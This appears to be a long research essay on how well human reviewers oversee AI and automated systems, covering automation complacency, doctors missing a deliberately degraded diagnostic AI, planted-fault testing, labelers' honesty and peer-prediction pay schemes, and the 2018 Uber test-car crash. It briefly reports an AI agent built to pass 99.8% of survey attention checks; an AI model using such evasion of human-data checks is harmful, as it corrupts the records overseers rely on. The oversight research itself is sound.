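The missed events are an example of automation complacency. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate. These errors are examples of automation bias, a term Skitka also uses for the missed events. Because every student had the same power to respond, the experiment shows that this power isn't enough to keep people alert, but not whether it helps.

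### Watching a system that usually works

Complacency takes a while to develop. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in two flight-simulator experiments and presented what it calls the first evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one of the experiments in more detail. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The software fixed most of the malfunctions, and people had ten seconds to catch each of the others.

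For some people, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent software were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changeable software were soon catching more than 80%. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the people who had used the consistent version improved but still did worse than the others.

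The researchers had predicted this result. They reasoned that people who repeatedly see automation behave the same way form an opinion of it early and stop checking, whereas people who see its reliability change stay unsure about it. Among people with consistent software, the number of faults left to catch, two or seven per block, made no significant difference. However, each group had only about six people, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

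People who had nothing to do except watch the gauges caught faults very efficiently, regardless of how the software behaved, so complacency in these experiments depended on having other work to do. In this respect, a labeler who only labels is in a better position than a decider who also answers complaints and writes explanations for blocked replies. The experiments varied the software's reliability and the number of tasks, but every participant had the power to correct a fault, just as the Uber safety driver could have braked at any moment.

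Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, came closer to varying authority. They varied how much control people kept in a navigation task while an expert system, an early kind of AI, did the rest. After the expert system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions. Keeping more control reduced this loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was that people shifted from actively working out an answer to passively watching a machine produce one.

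People with more control also did more of the work, and either could have kept them involved, so this isn't clear evidence that deciders stay more alert. In AI oversight, control and active work often don't go together. A decider who presses "approve" on a finished plan may do little thinking, while a labeler with no authority has to think actively to work out which of two replies is safer. If active thinking is what keeps people alert, the labeler could well be the more alert of the two.

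Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*, count both supervising an automated system and passively taking in information as being "out of the loop". Their remedy is intermediate levels of automation, in which a person and a machine share a task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that designers had usually given each task entirely to one or the other, and that sharing it might keep the person involved.

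### Having to answer every item

A passive monitor can do nothing for ten minutes while the system keeps running, but a labeler must answer each item before the next one appears. If he stops paying attention, he either leaves a gap in the record or clicks without looking, which may show up as errors on gold items. He also has no running system to take over in an emergency, so the slow recovery that Endsley and Kiris found matters much less for him.

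Answering every item doesn't guarantee independent thought. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images made up of dark and light cells and had to answer every time. The task was easy, and people made almost no errors on most kinds of image. But some of them had help from an AI that gave wrong advice on images with a 40/60 split. On those images, they made more errors than people working unaided, and some of them gave the AI's answer.

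Labelers who saw GPT-4's suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly. Requiring an answer protects well against missed items but does little to stop labelers from copying the AI's answer. A labeler who sees an AI's verdict before giving his own loses much of his advantage over a monitor.

Many deciders, like labelers, have to answer every item. The woman who must approve or block each chatbot reply can't let one pass by doing nothing, and she could copy the AI's verdict as easily as a labeler could. The classic research on monitoring gives more reason to worry about Goldenfein's system operators, who watch a system that runs by itself.

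### Doctors and a failing AI

Doctors have more expertise than those students, but that may not help them notice when an AI malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer for each recording, and participants had read that it was 96% accurate in validation tests.

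The researchers had edited the recommendations so that they got steadily worse. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about all ten recordings in the last block, and each had only two possible answers, so participants must have followed its bad advice 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

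Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people think for themselves, and Green has recommended something similar for government decisions. Cognitive forcing didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's advice first were right 65% of the time, while those who answered first were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

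The answers they gave before seeing the advice are more encouraging, because their accuracy didn't decline significantly across the four blocks. But from the second block onward, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, as they often changed answers that had been right.

They also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question their own judgment before questioning the AI. Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

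The problem with cognitive forcing in this trial was letting people revise their answers. If a hospital had kept the first answers, their accuracy wouldn't have depended on the AI. This supports having labelers judge without seeing the AI's answer at all, although that lowers accuracy when the AI is good. In the first block, the AI was more accurate than the participants, even when they had its help.

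The trial provides less evidence about vigilance for rare faults, because half of the recordings were abnormal and the AI's errors soon became common. The decline in the AI's reliability was also unusually steep and always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have influenced the results. No patient's care depended on the answers, so the participants had no more real authority than labelers. The researchers varied the AI's reliability and when its advice appeared.

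People notice an AI's errors much more often in some other tasks. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who had been warned that an AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who got no warning. Those errors were probably easier to notice than a misheard heart murmur. It is easy to give both labelers and deciders this kind of warning, but people who notice that an AI makes mistakes may still miss some of them.

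An organization can also detect a failing AI without relying on anyone's vigilance. Suppose a hospital sends 100 recordings a week to labelers who don't see the AI's answers. They are right 80% of the time, and their errors have nothing to do with the AI's. While the AI is 96% accurate, the proportion of recordings on which they agree with it is

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.776

If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the proportion becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Agreement drops from about 78 recordings a week to 56, a drop roughly five times the normal random variation (a standard deviation of about 4). The hospital would see the problem even if no labeler noticed anything unusual that week.

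Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers, who can track many cases at once, may be better placed to spot malfunctions than doctors working under time pressure. But someone would still need to catch the AI's errors in individual patients' diagnoses.

### When the label says "AI"

The heart-sound trial can't show whether participants deferred to the advice because it came from an AI or simply because it was advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, varied only the advice's stated source, which was either a colleague or an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others,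 making it too generous.

| | Average distance from the fair mark, suggestion from a colleague | Average distance from the fair mark, suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested mark too generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with a colleague's mark. They found no significant difference for generous marks, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out one just as large.

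Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the effect. That explanation seems weak, because the teachers rated ability only after grading, and the paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both situations.

Deference was clearest among teachers who were younger than 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers were less certain. Choosing reviewers because they are comfortable with AI may therefore not improve oversight.

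The experiment shows that people can fail to correct an error even when they don't have to search for it. It doesn't test whether they stay alert, since each teacher made only one judgment about a plainly visible error. A harsh mark is like a safety filter wrongly flagging a harmless reply, and a generous mark is like the filter passing a dangerous one. If the analogy holds, reviewers told that the filter is an AI would accept more of its false alarms, but the effect on the dangers it misses is unclear. Either way, a company can avoid the problem by not telling labelers where a verdict came from, whereas a decider who uses the system every day will usually know.

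### Accountability for what?

If deciders do stay more alert, it could be because they are held more accountable. A company could hold labelers more accountable too, without letting them decide anything.

The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

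Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Holding students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions led them to miss fewer events and follow fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, didn't have this benefit.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

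Accountability can also make labelers worse. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people online to do a task much like ordinary labeling. They sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each choice, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They earned $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

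Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won. Almog told half of them that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review had no other consequences, and the instructions didn't suggest that using the AI was good or bad. People who expected the review switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They were 55% more likely to say the call made them uncomfortable. Some seem to have accepted a lower chance of winning money to avoid looking dependent on the AI.

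Skitka and colleagues held people accountable for being right, whereas Almog held them accountable for how much they used the AI. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the results. Accountability may instead have made people rely less on the machine in both studies. That would have helped the students in the simulator, where the errors the researchers counted were caused by the machine, but hurt the people looking at blurred pictures, who would have done better to take the AI's advice more often. On this view, accountability makes people more independent but not necessarily more alert.

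A company that evaluates reviewers by how often they overrule an AI should therefore expect more overruling, but may not get better judgments. Colorado's hiring rules carry a similar risk.

It would be safer to ask reviewers to explain a random sample of their judgments, and to assess the explanations before anyone knows what the AI recommended. This would work for both labelers and deciders. But it may matter that deciders can expect questions about real harm, while labelers can expect only an audit. None of these experiments compared labelers with deciders.

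### Planting faults to keep people looking

Airports use a more direct method to keep screeners alert, called *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to flag it, and the screen then reveals that it was a test. This is meant to keep screeners looking for weapons by letting them find some regularly, even though real ones are rare. The software also records how many planted weapons they miss.

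In his commentary on the heart-sound trial, *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends the same approach for anyone who relies on human reviewers. He wants organizations to plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. Mitchell and colleagues made a similar suggestion for people who approve the work of AI agents.

Planted faults are most clearly useful for measurement. Suppose a company adds 50 dangerous replies to the batch of 1,000 that already contains 10. A reviewer catches 40 of the planted replies and 8 of the real ones. She caught 80% of the planted replies, so the company can estimate that the batch contained 8/0.8 = 10 real ones and that she missed 2. Without the planted replies, it would know only that she had found 8.

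This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the real dangers are subtler and she catches only 4 of the 10, the same calculation gives 4/0.8 = 5, and the company would conclude that she had missed one danger when she had missed six. Fifty tests also give only a rough estimate of her hit rate. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 80% will score between about 69% and 91% in most batches, so a manager shouldn't conclude much from one bad score.

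It is less clear that planted faults keep people alert. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had seven faults to catch every ten minutes did not do detectably better than people who had two. People did better when the software's reliability changed from one block to the next. This suggests that a company should plant faults unevenly, with busy and quiet periods, so that reviewers can't settle into a fixed idea of how reliable the AI is. That is a guess based on 24 people in a flight simulator, but it would be cheap to test.

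Planting faulty replies is simpler with labelers, because nothing they mark goes straight to a user. With a decider, the software has to block a planted reply even if she approves it. Her judgment of that reply is recorded but doesn't determine what the user sees, so in that case she is a data source without knowing it.

If she knows about the scheme, she may also start to doubt that the dangers she finds are real. With 50 planted dangers and 10 real ones, five out of six dangerous replies she sees are tests. Her doubt hardly matters when flagging a reply takes one click, since she can flag it either way. But when a warning means shutting down a system or waking a manager at night, she may delay because she assumes the reply is another test. A company could reduce this risk by letting her check privately, with one click, whether an item is a test before she raises the alarm, provided the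 software records her judgment first.

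## Whether people answer truthfully when their answers train a system

An alert labeler can still submit a label that doesn't reflect his judgment. In the bathroom example, he might notice the toxic gas but pick the dangerous reply because he likes its blunt style and wants chatbots to sound like that. He might pick the friendlier reply because he suspects the company prefers it. Or he might paste both replies into another chatbot and copy its choice without forming a judgment of his own.

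A company can't expect one remedy to work both for labelers who try to steer what the system learns and for labelers who copy answers, because those who copy may not care what it learns. People who know that their answers train a system could also become more careful. The most direct evidence on this comes from a bargaining game.

### Giving up money to teach an AI

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both players get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total.

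In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond online to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded them of this in every round. The researchers did not mention training to the other 103.

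The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other group did. The gap was modest, about a third of the typical spread between people, judging by the paper's test statistics. Both groups accepted about the same number of fair offers. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

Participants lost very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might accept unfair offers more often if the stakes were higher.

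The bonus rose to 15% in the later session, so participants might also have rejected offers in the hope of profiting from an AI that had learned to be generous. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told 127 people that they would face the AI they trained, and another 107 that only other people would face it. A control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the increase was nearly twice as large as in the first experiment. The two training groups did not detectably differ, so people were apparently willing to give up a little money to make an AI fairer to strangers. Both groups also rejected more of the fair offers than the control group did, mostly, it seems, those of $4.

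Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five studies. When participants played again two or three days later, knowing that they were no longer training an AI, those who had trained one the first time still rejected more unfair offers. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers also ran a version without the webcam icon, because the icon might have made people behave better by making them feel watched, as well as reminding them of the purpose. People still gave up money in that version.

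A third set of experiments tested whether people were planning ahead. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned from participants how to respond to offers, and participants would make offers to it in a later session. Someone trying to maximize their earnings would accept unfair offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following their intuitions about fairness rather than planning ahead.

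Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, doubts that participants felt a strong duty to improve AI. He says in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that they may have been "taking the easy way out" by following a natural urge to reject unfair offers. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives.

### More care or a distorted record?

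These experiments varied what people were told their choices would be used for, but not their power to decide the outcome. Every rejection settled that round for both players, so participants in the training groups were both deciders and data sources. The results are good evidence against the idea that people stop caring when told their choices will be used as data. They are weaker evidence about labelers, because labelers' answers don't settle an immediate outcome.

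One reading is that people took more care because an AI would learn from them. They held offers to a higher standard, even though it cost them money. If labelers did the same, they might judge a chatbot's dangerous advice more strictly than a friend's.

The other reading is that the AI received a distorted record. An AI trained on these choices would predict that people reject more offers than they normally do. Treiman gives the example of people who drive with unusual care because they are training a self-driving car. The car would learn to stop at every yellow light, which might be dangerous in a city where drivers behind it expect it to keep going.

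Which reading matters more depends on what the company wants. If it wants a chatbot that refuses to give dangerous advice, it may welcome labelers who are stricter than they are in private life, but their strictness will mislead it if it wants to predict how many users will find a refusal annoying. The experiments can't show whether the stricter choices were better, because the ultimatum game has no correct answers. People who had trained an AI also kept behaving differently than they otherwise would have, even when nobody was recording their choices for training, which complicates both readings.

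People who want to shape an AI don't always want to make it fair. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay and warn that people may teach an AI their own idea of fairness where no agreed definition exists.

### Sharing the training with others

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much influence each person had on the AI, which Treiman and colleagues did not do. They had students in Frankfurt make 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In many choices, one option paid the student more and the other paid the partner more. An algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st, which determined half of what both people earned from these decisions.

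Every student knew about the algorithm. The researchers varied how many people trained it and whose money it divided.

| Who trained the algorithm | Whose money it divided | Number of students choosing | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | The student's own pair | 34 | 66.0% |
| The student alone | Another pair | 30 | 68.5% |
| The student and one other person | Both trainers' pairs | 34 | 80.1% |
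| The student and 99 other people | The student's own pair | 29 | 80.3% |

Students behaved more selfishly when they shared the training of the algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing gave people an excuse, because they felt less responsible for what the algorithm did. A student with 1% of the influence also had less to gain from what the algorithm learned, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. Students who trained the algorithm for another pair had nothing to gain from it, and they were about as generous as those who trained it for themselves.

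This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether having little influence makes people worse data sources, and it seems that it does. However, sharing with one other person had as large an effect as sharing with 99. The card players in Fehr and colleagues' experiment also responded much more to whether they were in charge than to how much influence they had. If labelers respond the same way, it may hardly matter whether a label is one of five or one of 50,000.

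The groups were small, so the comparisons with the first row would have been less convincing if a few students had chosen differently. The students also gave up their own money to be generous, whereas a labeler who picks the safer reply gives up only the time it takes to read both. A tired labeler could use the same excuse to skip the reading, but the experiment measured generosity and didn't test how careful people are.

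Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people hold themselves to a higher standard when told they are training an AI, but to a lower one when told that many others are training it too, and paid labelers usually know both.

### Adapting to what the algorithm records

People also change their behavior to suit what they think an algorithm pays attention to. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone. Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4.

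Cen and colleagues also led half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, while the rest read that the study was about the tastes of the general population. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. The other group was more like labelers, since their answers would go into a general model and they would get nothing back. They gave less feedback, but that doesn't mean their feedback was less honest, since they may just have been listening to the songs. People who expected recommendations had more reason to slant their answers.

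In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they also changed their behavior on real platforms to influence what they would be shown. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want to see too much of it later. If a platform treats such a choice as a dislike, its data about the user is wrong, even though the user's behavior makes sense. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that this strategic behavior can help a platform at first, because it gives the algorithm the information it requires. But it corrupts the data for predicting what the same users would do under a different algorithm.

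A labeler could reason similarly. If he thinks chatbots have become too wordy, he might pick the shorter of two replies even when he judges the longer one slightly better. The reward model would then overestimate how much people dislike detail. The labeler has less reason to do this than a music listener, since he may never use the chatbot.

People who object to the training can also change what they supply. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the photo website Unsplash released 25,000 images for AI research in 2020, photographers changed the variety and novelty of what they uploaded. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. Most labelers can't choose what they label, but they can quit, and the ones who stay may not be typical.

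### Asking about facts or about rules

Two groups of honest people can give different labels when they are asked different questions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this by inventing four rules, covering dress, school meals, dogs in a building and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts.

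Twenty online workers looked at each item and said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker said any feature was present. Another 20 workers saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

The first method produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63%.

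The group that saw the rule also knew the context, which could have explained the difference. A dress may seem revealing in an office but not at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third group about the features and told them the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations. For meals and dogs, adding the context did not significantly change the answers about features.

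Part of the gap could arise because workers who label features answer several questions about each item, while those who judge the item as a whole answer only one. A worker with a 10% chance of saying yes to each of three doubtful features has a 27% chance of saying yes to at least one, if the answers are independent. But people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they gave their reasons, so the number of questions probably isn't the whole explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave close cases the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than wrongly describing a picture.

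This experiment varied the question and, for some groups, the context. No participant had real authority, and no label led to a dog's removal. The workers who judged violations were data sources like the others, yet they showed caution that one might expect only from a decider. A company may therefore be able to make labelers more cautious by asking them to judge whether a rule was broken. This isn't necessarily safer, because cautious labelers may give a doubtful reply the benefit of the doubt and let it through.

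The choice of question also affected the AI models trained on the labels. Models that learned from answers about features were worse at predicting people's judgments of violations and wrongly flagged more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding random errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data.

Asking labelers factual questions can work for measurement, but it is a poor way to train a filter that should block what people would block. To train such a filter, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend asking labelers directly whether the item breaks the rule.

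### Guessing what the client wants

Labelers who depend on a client for their income have a reason to report the client's opinion instead of their own. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied labelers who worked through three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 people, 41 of them workers.

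A worker identified as Gonzalo had to flag hateful posts on social media. The instructions gave obvious examples, but the real posts were harder to judge. He said clients marked his work wrong if he flagged a post they didn't consider hateful, and that they wouldn't object to a sentence like "kick the latinos out", which a Latino would read differently. He had to decide whether to report the insult he saw or predict what an American company would say about it.

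Many instructions threatened to ban people or withhold their pay for inaccurate answers, and accuracy meant agreement with the client. One set of instructions told workers "We value your individual opinion" and then warned that people who gave low-quality answers would lose their pay and their access to the work. A worker who disagreed with the client would have had good reason not to give their own opinion. Workers on the platforms also had no way to tell clients that a question was unclear or a category was missing.

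At the Argentine company, managers encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want". Most workers there said they would go along with the client's view when the instructions were unclear. They said clients knew what kind of system they were building and how they planned to sell it, so the client's interpretation usually made the most sense.

Answering as the client would isn't always dishonest. When labelers are asked whether a post breaks the client's policy, working out how the client interprets that policy is part of their job. It becomes a problem when the client wants to learn what people think, because the answers then reflect the client's opinion instead of theirs. It is also a safety problem, because workers who have learned to see things the client's way won't alert it to a danger it has overlooked. In one task, workers had to say whether images were racist, but the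 instructions excluded a type of antisemitic image that Miceli and Posada considered clearly racist.

The interviews show how the pressure works, but not how many answers it changes. Managers can put similar pressure on deciders, as they did on the Polish employment advisers, but Miceli and Posada didn't compare deciders with labelers. Besides authority, the Latin American workers lacked secure work and someone who would listen to an objection, both of which an employer could provide without letting them decide anything.

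### Copying an AI's answers

Labelers can ask a chatbot what to answer instead of guessing what the client wants. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written text.

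A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of workers used AI to write summaries when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another. When workers were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained less of the essential information.

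These figures may not apply to every kind of labeling. An AI saves a lot of time on writing a summary but less on choosing between two short replies, which takes a single click. But the figures date from 2023, and software can now do the clicking too. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) reports building an AI agent that answers surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Simple test questions can catch people who click at random, but passing them no longer shows that a person is answering.

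An answer copied from a chatbot may well be more accurate than the worker's own. But the company has paid for a human judgment and received an AI's, which it could have bought far more cheaply. Worse, the company doesn't know this, so if it uses the labels to test a chatbot, it may be checking one AI against another that makes the same mistakes. If five labelers all consult the same chatbot, their answers count as only one independent judgment.

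The workers who copied weren't necessarily careless about their role as data sources. These studies measured how common copying was and what reduced it, but they didn't vary people's authority or what they thought the summaries were for. Someone paid a fixed amount per item has a reason to copy whatever the work is for, and so does a decider who has to get through 1,200 replies in a shift.

### Paying for honest answers without knowing the truth

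A company can catch some false labels with gold items, but only where it already knows the answer. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to reward honesty on ordinary items by comparing labelers' answers with one another, an approach called *peer prediction*.

The obvious method is to pay two labelers when they agree, but it works badly. Suppose that 10% of replies are unsafe, and that Dana and Eli each judge any reply correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. The probability that they agree is

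0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If Dana stops reading and marks everything "safe", she agrees with Eli whenever he says "safe". He does so for 90% of the safe replies and 10% of the unsafe ones, or 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of all replies, so she earns as much as before. If Eli does the same, they always agree, and both earn more than they did by answering honestly.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a way around this. In its simplest form, Dana gets a point if she and Eli agree on a reply they have both judged. She loses a point if her answer on a second reply, which only she has judged, matches his answer on a third, which only he has judged. Neither knows in advance which replies count for which part. The deduction removes the credit for agreement they would reach without looking at the replies.

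Honest labelers earn more. Each says "unsafe" for 18% of replies, so their answers to two different replies match with probability 0.18² + 0.82² = 0.705. An honest pair earns 0.82 − 0.705, or about 0.115 points each on average. If both always say "safe", they gain one point and lose one every time, so they earn nothing.

Dana also scores higher on average if she answers truthfully when a reply looks unsafe to her. Half of those replies are unsafe. Eli flags 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the false alarms, so he calls half of them unsafe too. If Dana says "unsafe", she gains 0.5 points on average for agreement and loses only 0.18, because Eli rarely calls other replies unsafe. If she says "safe", she also gains 0.5 but loses 0.82. The scheme rewards answers that match more often than they would by chance, which gives people a reason to report a rare danger.

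The calculation assumes that Dana and Eli can base their answers only on their own honest impressions of each reply. If they have another way to agree, they can do well under the scheme without answering truthfully.

| What both labelers do | Agreement on the same reply | Agreement on different replies | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
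| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy an AI that flags 18% of replies | 100% | 70.5% | 0.295 |
| Say "unsafe" if the user's question has an odd number of words | 100% | about 50% | about 0.5 |

In the last row, Dana and Eli agree on a silly rule and earn more than four times as much as an honest pair. They have to conspire to do this, which a company can make difficult by pairing strangers at random. The row above it is more worrying, because people who copy the same AI earn two and a half times as much as honest labelers without doing the reading, and they don't have to conspire or even know about each other.

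The scheme can also fail when some labelers don't know enough. Suppose Dana knows that a certain mixture of cleaners gives off a toxic gas, and she is sure that Eli doesn't know this and will mark the reply "safe". If she says "unsafe", she gains nothing for agreement and loses 0.18 points on average. If she says "safe", she gains 1 point and loses 0.82 on average, which leaves her 0.18 ahead. The scheme therefore rewards her for hiding the danger when her knowledge is most valuable.

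Rewarding truthful answers with points won't stop people from answering untruthfully if they care more about what the AI learns than about the points. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' study gave up money to influence an AI, although the amounts were so small that a decent bonus might have changed their minds.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no peer-prediction scheme of this general kind can avoid the problem if people can coordinate on something easier to see than the truth. They recommend a simpler method, in which a trusted expert judges a small random share of the items and the company pays labelers for agreeing with her. Unlike gold items, these are ordinary replies, so labelers can't recognize them as tests, and the expert may find dangers that nobody planted.

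The company still has to set the payments carefully. With 10% of replies unsafe, someone who always says "safe" is right as often as Dana is. If a correct "unsafe" pays nine times as much as a correct "safe", and a correct "safe" pays one unit, Dana earns

0.1 × 0.9 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.62

units per checked reply, while someone who gives the same answer every time earns 0.9. Copying an AI still pays if the AI is as accurate as Dana, but copying its mistakes no longer does. On a disputed question, though, the expert's opinion is the only one that earns anything, so a labeler in Gonzalo's position would still have to guess what she thinks.

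## Cases where reviewers became labelers or approvals became routine

Most of the experiments on oversight lasted only a few hours, and few participants had jobs at stake. Real deployments last for months, but when employers change a reviewer's role, they usually also change her workload, tools or pay. For each case, it helps to ask what the reviewer could stop, what she had been told the work was for, how much time she had and what she missed. It is harder to work out what else could explain the miss.

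### The second seat in Uber's test cars

Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, used to carry two employees. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to brake or steer. The other, an "event tagger", sat next to the driver with a laptop and recorded notable events, such as an odd maneuver by the software. The driver was a decider, while the tagger was mainly a data source but could also shout a warning.

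In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A dashboard tablet replaced the laptop, and tagging while the car was moving took only one or two touches. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, Uber made the change because it let the company run more test cars and the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. One operator who had begun her training as a tagger switched to working alone on October 25.

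On the evening of March 18, 2018, the operator's car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

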